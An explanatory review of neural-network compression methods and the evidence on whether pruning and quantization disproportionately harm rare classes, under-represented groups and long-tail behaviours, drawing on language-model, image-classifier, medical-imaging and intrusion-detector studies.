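# What model compression does to rare behaviours, and how calibration data shapes what survives

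## How models are compressed and what their long tail is

Model compression makes a trained neural network smaller or less demanding to run while keeping its behaviour as close as possible to the original. The main reason to do it is to save memory. A language model with 175 billion weights, the numbers that make up the network, fills at least 320 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight. Just holding it in memory takes five 80-gigabyte graphics processors (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023, *SparseGPT*). Phones and other small devices have far less memory, and *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026) lists pruning, quantization and distillation as three common ways to fit a language model onto them.

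Developers usually judge a compressed model by an average, such as its accuracy on a benchmark, which gives most weight to whatever occurs most often. But a trained model also has many behaviours that each occur rarely, such as recognising an uncommon disease on a scan, naming the capital of a small country, writing in a minor language or refusing a dangerous request. These rare behaviours make up the long tail, and the frequent ones make up the head. Researchers disagree about whether compression harms the tail more than the head. Part of the disagreement is about the calibration set, a small sample of inputs that many compression methods run through the model to decide which weights to keep and how to correct the resulting errors.

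### Pruning, quantization and distillation

Pruning removes weights. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero, and the share of zeros is the model's sparsity. Structured pruning removes whole neurons or layers. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) removed every weight below a threshold size from an image classifier called AlexNet, then retrained the remaining weights to make up for the missing ones. This cut AlexNet from 61 million weights to 6.7 million without raising its error rate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Without the retraining, the network could lose only about half its weights before accuracy began to fall.

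Quantization keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so 4-bit quantization sets 16 levels across the range of the weights and replaces each weight with one of them. The simplest rule, round-to-nearest, uses the closest level and needs no data. Engineers can also quantize activations, the intermediate values that pass between layers while the model runs.

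Distillation trains a new and smaller model, the student, to imitate the outputs of the original, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, observed that a teacher's probabilities for wrong answers carry information. A classifier might give a photograph of a BMW a very small chance of being a garbage truck, and a much smaller one of being a carrot. To make such small numbers count in training, they softened the outputs with a temperature $T$:

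$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$ and $q_i$ is the resulting probability. Setting $T=1$ gives the network's ordinary output probabilities, and a higher $T$ flattens them. The student trains to match the teacher's flattened probabilities. On handwritten digits, a small network trained in the ordinary way made 146 test errors, the same network trained to match the teacher made 74, and the teacher made 67.

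Engineers often combine these techniques, and *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that the order matters because each step changes the model the next one works on. The techniques also differ in how much they degrade the model. In the side-by-side tests of *UniComp* (2026), quantized language models stayed closest to the originals, with almost no loss on tests of knowledge, though one of the two models declined on harder reasoning and multilingual tasks.

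### Choosing weights with a calibration set

Retraining is slow. Han and colleagues took 173 hours to retrain the pruned AlexNet, compared with 75 hours for the original training, and AlexNet is tiny by present standards. For language models with billions of weights, researchers therefore turned to one-shot methods, which compress the trained model in a single pass with no retraining. Frantar and Alistarh could prune a 175-billion-weight model in about four hours on one processor.

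The crudest one-shot method is magnitude pruning, which applies Han and colleagues' threshold rule without the retraining. It removes the weights with the smallest absolute values and uses no data. It fails badly on large language models. Frantar and Alistarh pruned half the weights of OPT-175B and measured its perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Magnitude pruning raised perplexity from 8.35 to about 43,000, while their own method, which uses a calibration set, gave 8.21.

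Why should size be such a poor guide? A weight does its work by multiplying an input, and in large language models a few inputs run about 100 times larger than the rest. A small weight on one of those inputs can matter more than a large weight elsewhere. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, built this into a method they call Wanda. For the weight $W_{ij}$, which connects input $j$ to output $i$, the score is

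$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

where $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ is the norm of input $j$ over the calibration set: square its value at every token (a word or piece of a word), add up the squares and take the root. Wanda then compares the weights that feed the same output and removes the lowest-scoring share of them. At 50% sparsity this left a model called LLaMA-7B with a perplexity of 7.26, against 5.68 for the intact model and 17.29 after magnitude pruning.

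SparseGPT goes further and also adjusts the weights that remain. It treats each layer as a separate problem. With $W$ the layer's weight matrix and $X$ its inputs on the calibration set, the aim is to find a mask $M$ of zeros and ones, and new weights $\widehat W$, that change the layer's output as little as possible:

$$\min_{M,\,\widehat W}\ \lVert WX - (M \odot \widehat W)X \rVert_2^2$$

An exact solution is out of reach for a large layer, so the program approximates it with a formula for removing one weight $w_m$ from a row. The formula gives the error $\varepsilon_m$ that the removal causes, and the best correction $\boldsymbol\delta_m$ to the other weights:

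$$\varepsilon_m = \frac{w_m^2}{(H^{-1})_{mm}}, \qquad \boldsymbol\delta_m = -\frac{w_m}{(H^{-1})_{mm}}\, H^{-1}_{:,m}, \qquad H = XX^{\top}$$

The matrix $H$ records how strongly the inputs are active and which of them are active together. In practice, the program adds a small constant to the diagonal of $H$ so that the inverse exists. Sun and colleagues show that if the correlations are ignored by keeping only the diagonal, the error reduces to the square of the Wanda score. In that sense, Wanda is SparseGPT without the correlations and the corrections.

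*GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) had already applied the same objective to quantization. It rounds the weights column by column, and after each rounding adjusts the remaining weights to offset the error. At 3 bits per weight, OPT-175B's perplexity rises into the thousands with round-to-nearest but is 8.68 with GPTQ.

All of these data-dependent methods used a calibration set of 128 passages, each 2,048 tokens long, drawn at random from C4, a large collection of cleaned web pages. Everything these methods measure about a model's inputs comes from those 262,144 tokens.

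A neuron with two inputs shows what can go wrong. Suppose the first weight is 0.9, on an input that is zero for every calibration token, and the second is 0.1, on an input with norm 10. Magnitude pruning would remove the 0.1. The Wanda scores are 0.9 × 0 = 0 and 0.1 × 10 = 1, so Wanda removes the 0.9. This is the right choice under the reconstruction objective, because it does not change the layer's output on the calibration set. But if a user types something unusual and the first input rises to 5, that input would add 4.5 to the neuron's output in the original model and adds zero in the pruned one. The correction step cannot prevent this, because it adjusts other weights only to the extent that their inputs vary with the removed weight's input, which is always zero during calibration.

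An input that never fires gets a score of zero, but that is the extreme case. Most people probably think of a rare behaviour as one that shows up on a handful of tokens, and the inputs for that kind of behaviour get low but nonzero scores.

The norm grows with the square root of the number of tokens on which an input fires. An input that takes the value 5 on 100 of the 262,144 tokens, and zero elsewhere, has a norm of 50. An input that has the value 1 on every token has a norm of 512. A weight on the rarer input therefore has to be about ten times as large to get the same score, even though that input is five times as strong when it fires.

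### Behaviours that the sample leaves out

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives more than zero probability. A small sample covers only part of that support, because it misses many possible inputs that some user will eventually type. If the passages are independent draws, a behaviour that occurs in 1% of passages is missing from all 128 with probability $0.99^{128}$, or about 28%. One that occurs in 0.1% of passages is missing about 88% of the time, and a sample would need roughly 3,000 passages to have a 95% chance of including it at least once.

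A larger sample can't cover some behaviours, because the source has already excluded them. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced C4, describes cleaning rules that drop any page containing a curly bracket (as a sign of computer code), any page with a word from a list of obscenities, and any page that a language detector rates as less than 99% likely to be English. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that the curly-bracket rule removed 2.8% of the tokens from its own web text. Some Python can still get past this rule because it uses few curly brackets, but most JavaScript and C can't.

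A rare behaviour can survive compression even when the calibration sample contains no examples of it, because it shares most of its weights with common behaviours. A sentence in Swahili passes through the same matrices as a sentence in English, so English calibration text will protect whatever inputs the two have in common. Hinton and colleagues tested this for distillation by leaving every image of a 3 out of the student's training material. The student still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test, and 98.6% of them after the experimenters raised a single bias, which sets how readily the network outputs "3". The student had information that a pruned model lacks, since the teacher's softened outputs for other digits still showed which of them looked a little like a 3.

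Pruning offers a similar but weaker hint. When Sun and colleagues cut the calibration set to a single passage of 2,048 tokens, the perplexity of LLaMA-7B at 50% sparsity was 7.66 instead of 7.26. A passage that short contains very little of the English language, so most of what the model could still do was missing from the sample. But perplexity is an average, and losing a minor skill would hardly change it.

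Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Distributed Specialization*, fixed neurons in the last layer of several small language models at their average activity, one at a time, and measured how much the models' predictions changed. About 1% of the neurons had an outsized influence on rare tokens, while no such group stood out for common tokens. The influential neurons were scattered through the layer, with no separate module or dedicated route leading to them. The models thus process rare tokens with the same components as common ones, but rely heavily on a small fraction of those components. The experiment did not involve compression, so it doesn't show whether pruning tends to damage or spare that fraction.

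*Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) takes the more pessimistic view, for medical images. Its explanation is that frequent diseases appear repeatedly in training, so the network builds redundant representations of them, while rare diseases depend on fewer pathways and have fewer alternatives when weights are removed. If that is right, performance on rare cases can decline even under methods that use no calibration data. Abilities missing from the calibration data also sometimes seem to be lost. In *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) found that heavy pruning using C4 as calibration data almost eliminated a model's ability to write code.

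### What "rare" can mean

Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) reviewed the literature in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* and found no agreed definition of the long tail. They sorted its contents by language, culture, specialist domain and time. For compression, it is more useful to ask where a behaviour is rare.

A behaviour may be rare in the training data. This affects how well the model learned it, because a fact's expected contribution to the weight updates is proportional to how often the fact appears. The measured rarity depends on what is counted. A question about a capital city involves both a country and a city, and their frequencies can differ a lot. In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) found that the city's frequency predicted whether the answer survived damage to the model, but the country's frequency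 did not after they controlled for the city's.

A behaviour may also be rare among the inputs a model receives in use. Amharic is scarce in most training data, but it could be the language of nearly every request at a clinic in Addis Ababa. Conversely, developers may train a chat model on thousands of requests for help with a weapon, though an ordinary user never sends one.

A behaviour can also be rare among the model's outputs. At each step, a language model gives a probability to every token it could produce next, and a correct but unusual name may get one in a thousand. Badhe and colleagues note that common ways of generating text discard such candidates outright. Discarding them from a teacher's outputs during distillation raises a related problem. An output such as the word "no" can be improbable in one context but common in the training data as a whole.

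The calibration set doesn't exactly match any of these distributions. Wanda and SparseGPT are affected by how often a behaviour occurs in the calibration text, which can differ greatly from how often it occurs elsewhere. For example, programming is a common use of language models, and code is a large part of what many of them produce, but C4's cleaning rules exclude most code.

### Measuring what a model has lost

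The simplest measure of loss is the absolute drop, the original score minus the compressed score, in percentage points. Retention is the compressed model's score divided by the original's on the same test. For example, *UniComp* reports that LLaMA-3.1-8B pruned with Wanda had a retention of 84% on knowledge and 40% on reasoning. Known-item loss is the share of questions that the compressed model gets wrong, among those the original model got right.

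These measures can rank the same two groups differently. The numbers below are invented, with 1,000 questions in each group.

| | Head | Tail |
|---|---|---|
| Right before compression | 600 | 200 |
| Right before, wrong after | 120 | 80 |
| Wrong before, right after | 30 | 40 |
| Right after compression | 510 | 160 |
| Absolute drop | 9 points | 4 points |
| Retention | 85% | 80% |
| Known-item loss | 20% | 40% |

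The head's absolute drop is more than twice the tail's, but the tail has the greater known-item loss. Retention lies between these two measures because answers that change from wrong to right offset some of those that change from right to wrong, and they offset more in a group that had few right answers to begin with.

Published results depend on this choice. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) grouped questions by the popularity of their subject. After mild compression, questions about popular subjects still had the highest accuracy but also the lowest retention. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) measured known-item loss in models with 4-bit activations, and its results suggest the opposite. Of the questions each model had originally answered correctly, it lost 43–51% of those that none of three comparison models could answer, compared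 with 6–9% of those that all three could.

Known-item loss also has a weakness, because some of the original right answers were lucky guesses, which are more common on obscure questions and may be undone by any disturbance. To check for this, the quantization study compared questions that the model had answered with similar confidence, and a wide gap remained. Guessing distorts retention as well. On a test with four options per question, a model that falls from 28% to 25% has a retention of 89%, although it now does no better than chance. Wang and Bagci avoid this by subtracting the chance score from both scores before dividing, which gives a retention of zero in this example.

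Any measure has to be applied to the rare group separately. Suppose 100 of a test's 10,000 questions (1%) concern a rare skill, and a model gets 80% right on both these and the common questions. If compression completely destroys the rare skill and leaves the rest untouched, the total falls from 8,000 right answers to 7,920, so the score drops from 80% to 79.2%, a retention of 99%. If the compressed model also answers 80 more of the 9,900 common questions correctly, the score does not change.

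## Pruned image classifiers and their rare classes

The claim that compression disproportionately harms performance on unusual cases comes mainly from work on image classifiers. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the small drop in accuracy after pruning is spread evenly across classes. The figures below come from the paper's 2021 revision.

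The researchers trained 30 networks without pruning and 30 more at each level of sparsity. Comparing just one original network with one pruned network would not reliably show the effect of pruning, because even two unpruned networks classify many images differently if they start training from different random weights. The researchers did this for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, for CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten classes, and for CelebA, which has celebrity photographs that the networks sorted into blond and not blond. They removed the smallest weights in stages during training, and a removed weight could return if later training made it large again.

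For each class, they subtracted a network's overall accuracy from its accuracy on that class. They then used a t-test to compare the 30 pruned networks with the 30 original ones. A significant result means that the class lost clearly more than the average, or clearly less. The results for ImageNet were:

| Compression | Overall accuracy | Classes significantly affected | Images whose most common label changed |
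|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit, dynamic range | 76.10% | 144 | 2,193 |
| 8-bit, fixed point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

At 90% sparsity, overall accuracy fell by about four points, but 637 classes moved significantly away from the average. Some did better than average, but the losses were larger than the gains, so a few classes accounted for much of the lost accuracy. The smallest counts of such classes mean little, because a test with a 5% threshold will flag about 50 of 1,000 classes by chance.

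Hooker and colleagues conclude that quantization does less uneven damage than pruning, which holds for a given saving in memory. Fixed-point quantization from 32-bit to 8-bit weights cuts their memory by 75% and affected 119 classes, while removing 70% of the weights, which saves no more memory, affected 372. But pruning affected fewer classes at equal accuracy. Removing 30% of the weights left accuracy at 76.46%, the same as quantization, and affected 68 classes.

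ImageNet's classes are similar in size, so rarity can't explain much of this result. The affected classes must differ in some other way, such as how hard they are to tell apart. On CIFAR-10, an easier task with equal-sized classes, pruning never significantly affected more than two of the ten classes.

### Images on which the networks disagree

The last column of the table counts what the study calls pruning identified exemplars. For each image $i$, the researchers took the label that most of the 30 original networks chose, $y^M_{i,0}$, and the label that most of the 30 networks at sparsity $t$ chose, $y^M_{i,t}$. The image is an exemplar if the two differ:

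$$\text{PIE}_{i,t} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y^M_{i,0} \neq y^M_{i,t} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The definition does not use the correct label, so it also works on unlabelled images. A later section covers its use for auditing. It tends to pick out images on which the original networks already disagreed. If 16 of 30 networks label an image "canoe" and 14 label it "paddle", a slight change is enough to reverse the majority. Storing the weights with 16 bits barely affects accuracy, yet it changed the majority label on 2,019 images, which is more images than pruning 30% of the weights changed. ImageNet probably has about 2,000 images with such narrow majorities that almost any new set of networks would reverse some of them.

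The unpruned networks did badly on these images. On the exemplars found at 90% sparsity, an ImageNet network was right 39.8% of the time, compared with 76.8% on the whole test set. The corresponding figure for CelebA was 50.4%, about chance for a task with two possible answers.

To find out what was unusual about the exemplars, the researchers asked 85 volunteers to describe 1,230 ImageNet images without telling them which ones were exemplars.

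| What the volunteers reported | Exemplars | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Label wrong, or image too unclear to support it | 20.1% | 8.9% |
| Several objects that could each supply the label | 59.2% | 39.5% |
| Very similar classes, such as rock crab and fiddler crab | 43.6% | 8.9% |
| Drawing, sculpture or other abstract version | 5.8% | 3.4% |
| Blur, overlaid text or other corruption | 13.7% | 14.4% |

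Part of what pruning "forgets" is noise. If a photograph shows a desk with a screen, a keyboard and a mouse, and its official label is "mouse", a network that switches from "mouse" to "screen" hasn't lost a skill. *Measure Twice, Cut Once* (2021), a paper on measuring bias in compressed networks, likewise says that not every exemplar represents a problem. But telling a rock crab from a fiddler crab is a real skill, and the two groups of images differed most in fine distinctions of this kind.

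Another experiment in the 2019 study gives better evidence of real loss. It tested the networks on ImageNet pictures with artificial corruptions, which have the same labels as the clean pictures, including any errors. On clean pictures, networks at 90% sparsity kept 95% of their original accuracy. With impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, pruning cut accuracy from 42.2% to 25.3%, so the networks kept only 60%. With a change in brightness, they kept 92%. Label noise can't account for the difference, so pruning must have removed some ability to cope with unusual input.

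### Under-represented groups

CelebA is a better test of rarity because its groups differ greatly in size. Blond women make up 14% of the training photographs and blond men 0.85%. ("Women" here means everyone without the dataset's "male" label.) *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) examined how pruning affected men and women in the blond-hair task.

At 95% sparsity, overall accuracy fell from 94.7% to 93.4%. The study's best-known figure is the increase in the false positive rate, the share of non-blond people whom the network classifies as blond, which rose by 49.5% for men and 6.3% for women. These are relative increases in low rates, from 0.93% to about 1.39% for men and from 4.12% to about 4.38% for women. The extra errors for men also fall on non-blond men, who are not a rare group.

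The share of blond people whom the network misses says more about the rare group. Converting the study's figures into the measures from the previous section gives:

| | Blond women | Blond men |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised before pruning | 80.9% | 37.4% |
| Recognised at 95% sparsity | 73.2% | 32.1% |
| Absolute drop | 7.7 points | 5.3 points |
| Retention | 90% | 86% |

Pruning lowered the network's detection rate by more percentage points for blond women, but by a slightly larger proportion of the original rate for blond men. This is much weaker evidence that pruning especially harms the rare group than the 49.5% figure appears to be. The original network already missed nearly two thirds of blond men, and the disparity between the groups before pruning was far larger than what pruning added.

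Paganini (2020), in *Prune Responsibly*, looked for the effect of frequency across 120,906 pruned models. They covered four network designs, eight image datasets and seven ways of choosing what to prune. In each run, Paganini removed 20% of the remaining weights, retrained the network, and repeated this 20 times, which leaves about 1% of the weights. A regression then predicted the accuracy $a_c$ on each class $c$:

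$$a_c = C\,a_c^0 + E\,r_c + F\,H_c + \text{terms for sparsity, dataset, network and method}$$

Here $a_c^0$ is the class's accuracy before pruning, $r_c$ measures how over- or under-represented the class is in training, and $H_c$ is the average entropy of its images, a measure of how varied their pixel values are. Including $a_c^0$ separates the effect of pruning from how hard each class already was. The model explained about 75% of the variation. $E$ was positive and $F$ negative, so among classes with the same starting accuracy and sparsity, rarer and more visually complex ones had lower accuracy after pruning.

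With almost a million class results, even a tiny effect would be statistically significant, so the regression is much stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its importance. A linear regression also doesn't account for the fact that accuracy must lie between 0 and 1, as Paganini acknowledges.

One of Paganini's case studies shows that group averages can hide large losses for individuals. When a network that read handwritten digits was pruned to 98.6% sparsity, its accuracy fell from about 97% to 78%, with similar drops across three groups of writers made up of students and government employees. But for one writer, accuracy fell from 100% to 47.7%. The drops tended to be larger for writers whose digits leaned more or whose strokes were unusually heavy or light.

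### Why small groups may be more sensitive

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, offer a mathematical explanation. Let $\theta^*$ be the trained weights, $\bar\theta$ the weights after pruning, and $J(\theta; D_a)$ the average loss (the quantity that training minimises) on the examples $D_a$ of group $a$. The extra loss that pruning causes for the group is $R(a) = J(\bar\theta; D_a) - J(\theta^*; D_a)$. Expanding the loss around the trained weights gives an upper bound:

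$$R(a) \le \lVert g_a \rVert \, \lVert \bar\theta - \theta^* \rVert + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda(H_a)\, \lVert \bar\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 + O\!\left(\lVert \bar\theta - \theta^* \rVert^3\right)$$

The distance $\lVert \bar\theta - \theta^* \rVert$ measures how far pruning moved the weights and is the same for every group. Groups differ in the gradient $g_a$, which gives the slope of the group's loss at the trained weights, and in $\lambda(H_a)$, the largest curvature of that loss. ($H_a$ is the matrix of second derivatives, unrelated to the $H$ in SparseGPT.) The same pruning can raise the loss more for a group whose loss is steep or sharply curved.

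Small groups tend to have steeper losses because training stops where the gradient of the total loss is zero, which doesn't require each group's gradient to be zero. With two groups, $a$ and $b$, the two only have to cancel:

$$\frac{|D_a|}{|D|}\, g_a + \frac{|D_b|}{|D|}\, g_b = 0$$

If $a$ has 900 examples and $b$ has 100, then $g_b$ must be nine times as long as $g_a$ and point the opposite way. The solution is close to the best weights for the large group, but the small group's loss still has a clear slope there.

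The argument has gaps. With three or more groups, the gradients can cancel in many ways, and a small group need not have the largest gradient. If the network fits every training example almost perfectly, all the gradients are close to zero and the sizes of the groups make no difference. With two groups, the gradients point in opposite directions, so a small change that hurts one group through the first term helps the other, and pruning could move the weights in the direction that favours the small group. The theory explains why a small group's performance is less stable, but not why it should usually get worse.

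The experiments partly fill these gaps. Tran and colleagues trained networks to classify faces from the UTKFace dataset into five ethnic categories. The largest, "White", had 42% of the images, and pruning barely changed its accuracy, which even rose at high sparsity. "Others", with 7%, started with lower accuracy and a larger gradient, and pruning sharply reduced its accuracy. The researchers also copied one group's images up to 20 times over, and its gradient shrank as its share of the data grew, as the theory predicts.

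Curvature brings in a second factor, distance from the decision boundary, the point at which a classifier switches from one answer to another. For a network $f$ that gives the probability of one of two classes,

$$\lambda(H_a) \le \frac{1}{|D_a|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_a} \Big[ f(x)\big(1-f(x)\big)\,\lVert \nabla_\theta f(x)\rVert^2 + |f(x)-y|\;\lambda\big(\nabla^2_\theta f(x)\big) \Big]$$

The product $f(x)(1-f(x))$ is 0.25 when the network's output $f(x)$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when it is 0.99. An image near the decision boundary has a small margin between the top score and the next highest, so a small change in the weights can flip the answer. This also applies to difficult images in common classes, which fits the ImageNet results, where the affected images were those the networks had classified with low confidence.

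Tran and colleagues' remedy is to retrain the network with a penalty whenever a group's average loss differs from the overall average. Equalising the losses also tends to equalise gradients and curvature, and is more than ten times faster than controlling those directly. On two large networks, the penalty narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups with little or no drop in accuracy. The results for a small network were mixed. At 90% sparsity, applying the penalty after pruning cut the gap between age groups from 13.4 points to 5, but overall accuracy fell from 55.9% to 47.2%. At 70% sparsity, the gap grew slightly, from 15.2 to 16.3 points. The method also requires knowing the groups in advance and labelling them.

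### Rare diseases in medical images

Medical image collections have a much longer tail of rare classes. *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?* (Holste, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used two collections of chest X-rays, NIH-CXR-LT with 112,120 images and MIMIC-CXR-LT with 257,018. Each X-ray can show several of about 20 findings. The researchers trained 30 networks on each collection, then removed the smallest weights in one step, without retraining.

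Each disease's score was its average precision, which is high when the network ranks images that show the disease above those that don't. The mean score over all diseases first fell significantly at 65% sparsity for NIH and 60% for MIMIC. Rare diseases generally declined earlier. The sparsity at which a disease first lost 20% of its score correlated with its frequency in training (rank correlation 0.61 for NIH and 0.93 for MIMIC). At 95% sparsity, rarer diseases had also lost a larger share of their scores (correlation 0.75 in both collections). The scores for rare hernia and common infiltration declined along very different curves.

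The measure probably exaggerates this pattern. A network that ranks images at random gets an average precision about equal to the finding's share of the images, which in the NIH test set is 38% for "no finding" and 0.3% for calcification of the aorta. Suppose the network originally scored 0.60 on both. A 20% loss lowers both scores to 0.48, which removes more than half of the network's advantage over chance for "no finding" but only a fifth for calcification. So even if the network lost that advantage at the same rate for both, its score for "no finding" would take longer to fall by 20%. Subtracting the chance score, as Wang and Bagci do for language models, would correct for this.

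Holste and colleagues also adapted the exemplar idea in a test that doesn't depend on average precision. They used the original and pruned networks to rank all the findings for each X-ray from most to least likely, then picked the 5% of images on which the two rankings agreed least. The five rarest findings were 3 to 15 times as common in these exemplars as in the rest of the images. Six radiologists rated 120 of the exemplars slightly harder to diagnose and lower in quality than 120 other images, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

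Besides frequency, co-occurrence also had an influence, and the network's performance tended to decline similarly on diseases that often occur together. Emphysema is much more common than pneumomediastinum (air in the centre of the chest), and the expected difference between their curves based on frequency alone was about 0.58, where zero means identical. The actual difference was 0.18. This may be because the network uses some of the same features for both diseases, which would partly protect its performance on the rarer one.

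Holste and colleagues tested only magnitude pruning. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, published in September 2026, compared magnitude pruning, random pruning, SNIP and GraSP on NIH-CXR-LT and on a set of photographs of eight kinds of skin lesion. The most common X-ray label had 507 times as many training images as the rarest, and for skin lesions the ratio was 54. SNIP keeps the weights with the largest $|\theta_i \, \partial L/\partial \theta_i|$, an estimate of how much the loss $L$ would change without weight $\theta_i$. GraSP keeps the weights that best preserve the gradients needed for further training.

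The rarer classes generally declined earlier with all four methods, though individual classes broke the pattern. The method made a large difference to how much was lost overall:

| Method | Effect as sparsity rises to 95% |
|---|---|
| SNIP | Gradual decline, and some classes improve at first |
| GraSP | Immediate loss, then a slow decline |
| Magnitude | Little loss at first, then a sudden collapse |
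| Random | Severe loss for common and rare classes even at low sparsity |

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers retrained the networks after SNIP and GraSP but not after magnitude or random pruning. Retraining could account for much of SNIP's advantage. SNIP also chose its weights before the network was trained on any medical images, so pruning could not have removed anything learned about rare diseases. Its rare classes did worse because a sparse network learned them less well. This suggests that networks need spare capacity to learn rare classes, whatever rule picks the weights, although the study uses the same relative scores as Holste and colleagues and has the same problem with chance.

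### A collapse caused by the pruning recipe

*Input-Layer Starvation* (Biswas, 2026) describes a case in which most of the uneven damage was avoidable, whereas all of the work above treats such damage as a consequence of having fewer weights. The model in that case is an intrusion detector for small internet-connected devices. It takes 39 numbers describing a stretch of network traffic and classifies the traffic as one of 34 types, 33 of them attacks.

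Biswas removed the smallest 80% of the weights in every layer and then retrained the network briefly. Accuracy fell from 70.8% to 55.2%. Macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and gives all classes equal weight, halved from 0.542 to 0.271. Half of the 34 classes lost at least ten points of recall, the share of a class's examples that the network labels correctly. The network still flagged most attacks but often misclassified the type, and it flagged 56% of harmless traffic as an attack, up from 29%. Macro-F1 ranged from 0.009 to 0.405 across five networks trained in the same way.

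The collapse came from the detector's first layer, which has 192 weights, arranged in 64 filters of three, while the next layer has 24,576. Removing 80% of the weights from each layer left the first with 38. A filter loses all three of its weights with a probability of about $0.8^3$, or 51%, and in practice about 29 of the 64 filters were cut off from the input entirely. The later layers received the input only through the other 35, most of which had a single weight left. A shortage of weights across the whole network could not explain the collapse, because a simpler kind of network with fewer remaining weights lost only 0.013 of its macro-F1.

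Biswas tested this explanation by changing the first layer and little else:

| First layer (rest of the network about 80% pruned) | First-layer weights left | Loss of macro-F1 | Damaged classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 192 | 0.013 | 2 |
| Half pruned | 96 | 0.055 | 4 |
| 80% pruned | 38 | 0.271 | 17 |
| 95% pruned | 10 | 0.526 | 25 |
| One size threshold for the whole network | 136 | 0.014 | 0 |

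The method in the last row removes the same total number of weights as uniform pruning, but lets the number vary between layers. The first layer's weights happened to be relatively large, so it kept 71% of them. Leaving too few weights in the first layer of the simpler network caused a similar collapse. Gradual pruning that allowed weights to return did not prevent the problem. It lost 0.165 when every layer had the same sparsity and 0.029 with a single threshold.

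The damage depended on how the surviving weights were spread across filters as well as on how many there were. When Biswas kept 96 first-layer weights, the loss was 0.212 if they were packed into 32 filters and 0.018 if they were spread over all 64. A version of the detector with only 32 filters lost 0.047 with 38 weights left, because most of its filters were still connected to the input. The prediction that damage would depend on the absolute number of surviving weights was one of 34 that failed, out of 72 that received a verdict.

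The network still held the information needed to recognise many of the classes that seemed lost. The detector uses batch normalisation, which rescales the values in each channel with a mean and variance stored during training. After pruning and retraining, a few first-layer channels had the wrong stored means. Recomputing these statistics from unlabelled training data, without changing any weights, raised macro-F1 from 0.271 to 0.502 and reduced the number of damaged classes from 17 to one.

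Biswas calculates the avoidable damage, which is due to the recipe, as the total loss minus the loss that remains when the first layer is protected. On the first dataset, this is $0.271 - 0.013 = 0.258$, or 95% of the total. On a second traffic dataset, the total was 0.256 and the remaining loss was 0.065, so the recipe accounted for about 75%. Biswas compares the remaining loss with the uneven damage in image networks. On the first dataset, it consisted mainly of worse recognition of two kinds of flooding attack that the network had trouble telling from closely related attacks.

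The remainder is better read as an upper limit on the intrinsic damage, since a different recipe might reduce it further. Pruning with a single threshold left the overall loss almost unchanged but distributed it differently between the two attacks. Recall fell by 2.4 points on one, compared with 16.5 when the first layer was protected, and by 30.4 points on the other, compared with 20.5. The table still shows no damaged classes for this recipe because a class counts as damaged only if at least three of the five networks lose enough on it, and only two did.

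### Intrinsic damage in image networks

The intrusion detector results don't overturn the image results, and Biswas doesn't claim that they do. ResNet-50's first layer has 9,408 weights, with 147 in each filter. If pruning removed 80% of the layer's weights at random, the chance of a given filter losing all 147 would be less than one in a trillion. The standard software for gradual pruning, the method Hooker and colleagues used, also leaves the first layer untouched. Holste and colleagues used a single threshold for the whole network, which is one of the two changes that fixed the intrusion detector.

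But other parts of the pruning procedure, such as retraining, may still matter. Without retraining, Han and colleagues could remove only about half of AlexNet's weights before accuracy fell. The chest X-ray networks, also not retrained, began to fail when 60% to 65% of their weights were removed. Retraining might well have preserved accuracy on some of the rare diseases at that point, but Holste and colleagues' results can't show how many.

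The most direct evidence on recipes for image networks comes from Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh's *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023). They returned to CelebA, used one threshold for the whole network instead of one per layer, and trained for longer. They also measured bias differently, checking whether a network exaggerates links in the data. If women make up 80% of the people who wear earrings in the test photographs, but 90% of those the network labels as wearing them, it has amplified the link by 10 percentage points.

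With this recipe, they could remove 90% to 95% of the weights without a significant increase in bias. They attribute the improvement over the earlier CelebA work to the single threshold and the longer training, but they changed both together, so it isn't clear which mattered more. Bias also depended on what the network was trained to recognise. An unpruned network trained only on oval faces amplified the link with gender by 0.15, compared with 0.04 for one that learned 40 attributes together.

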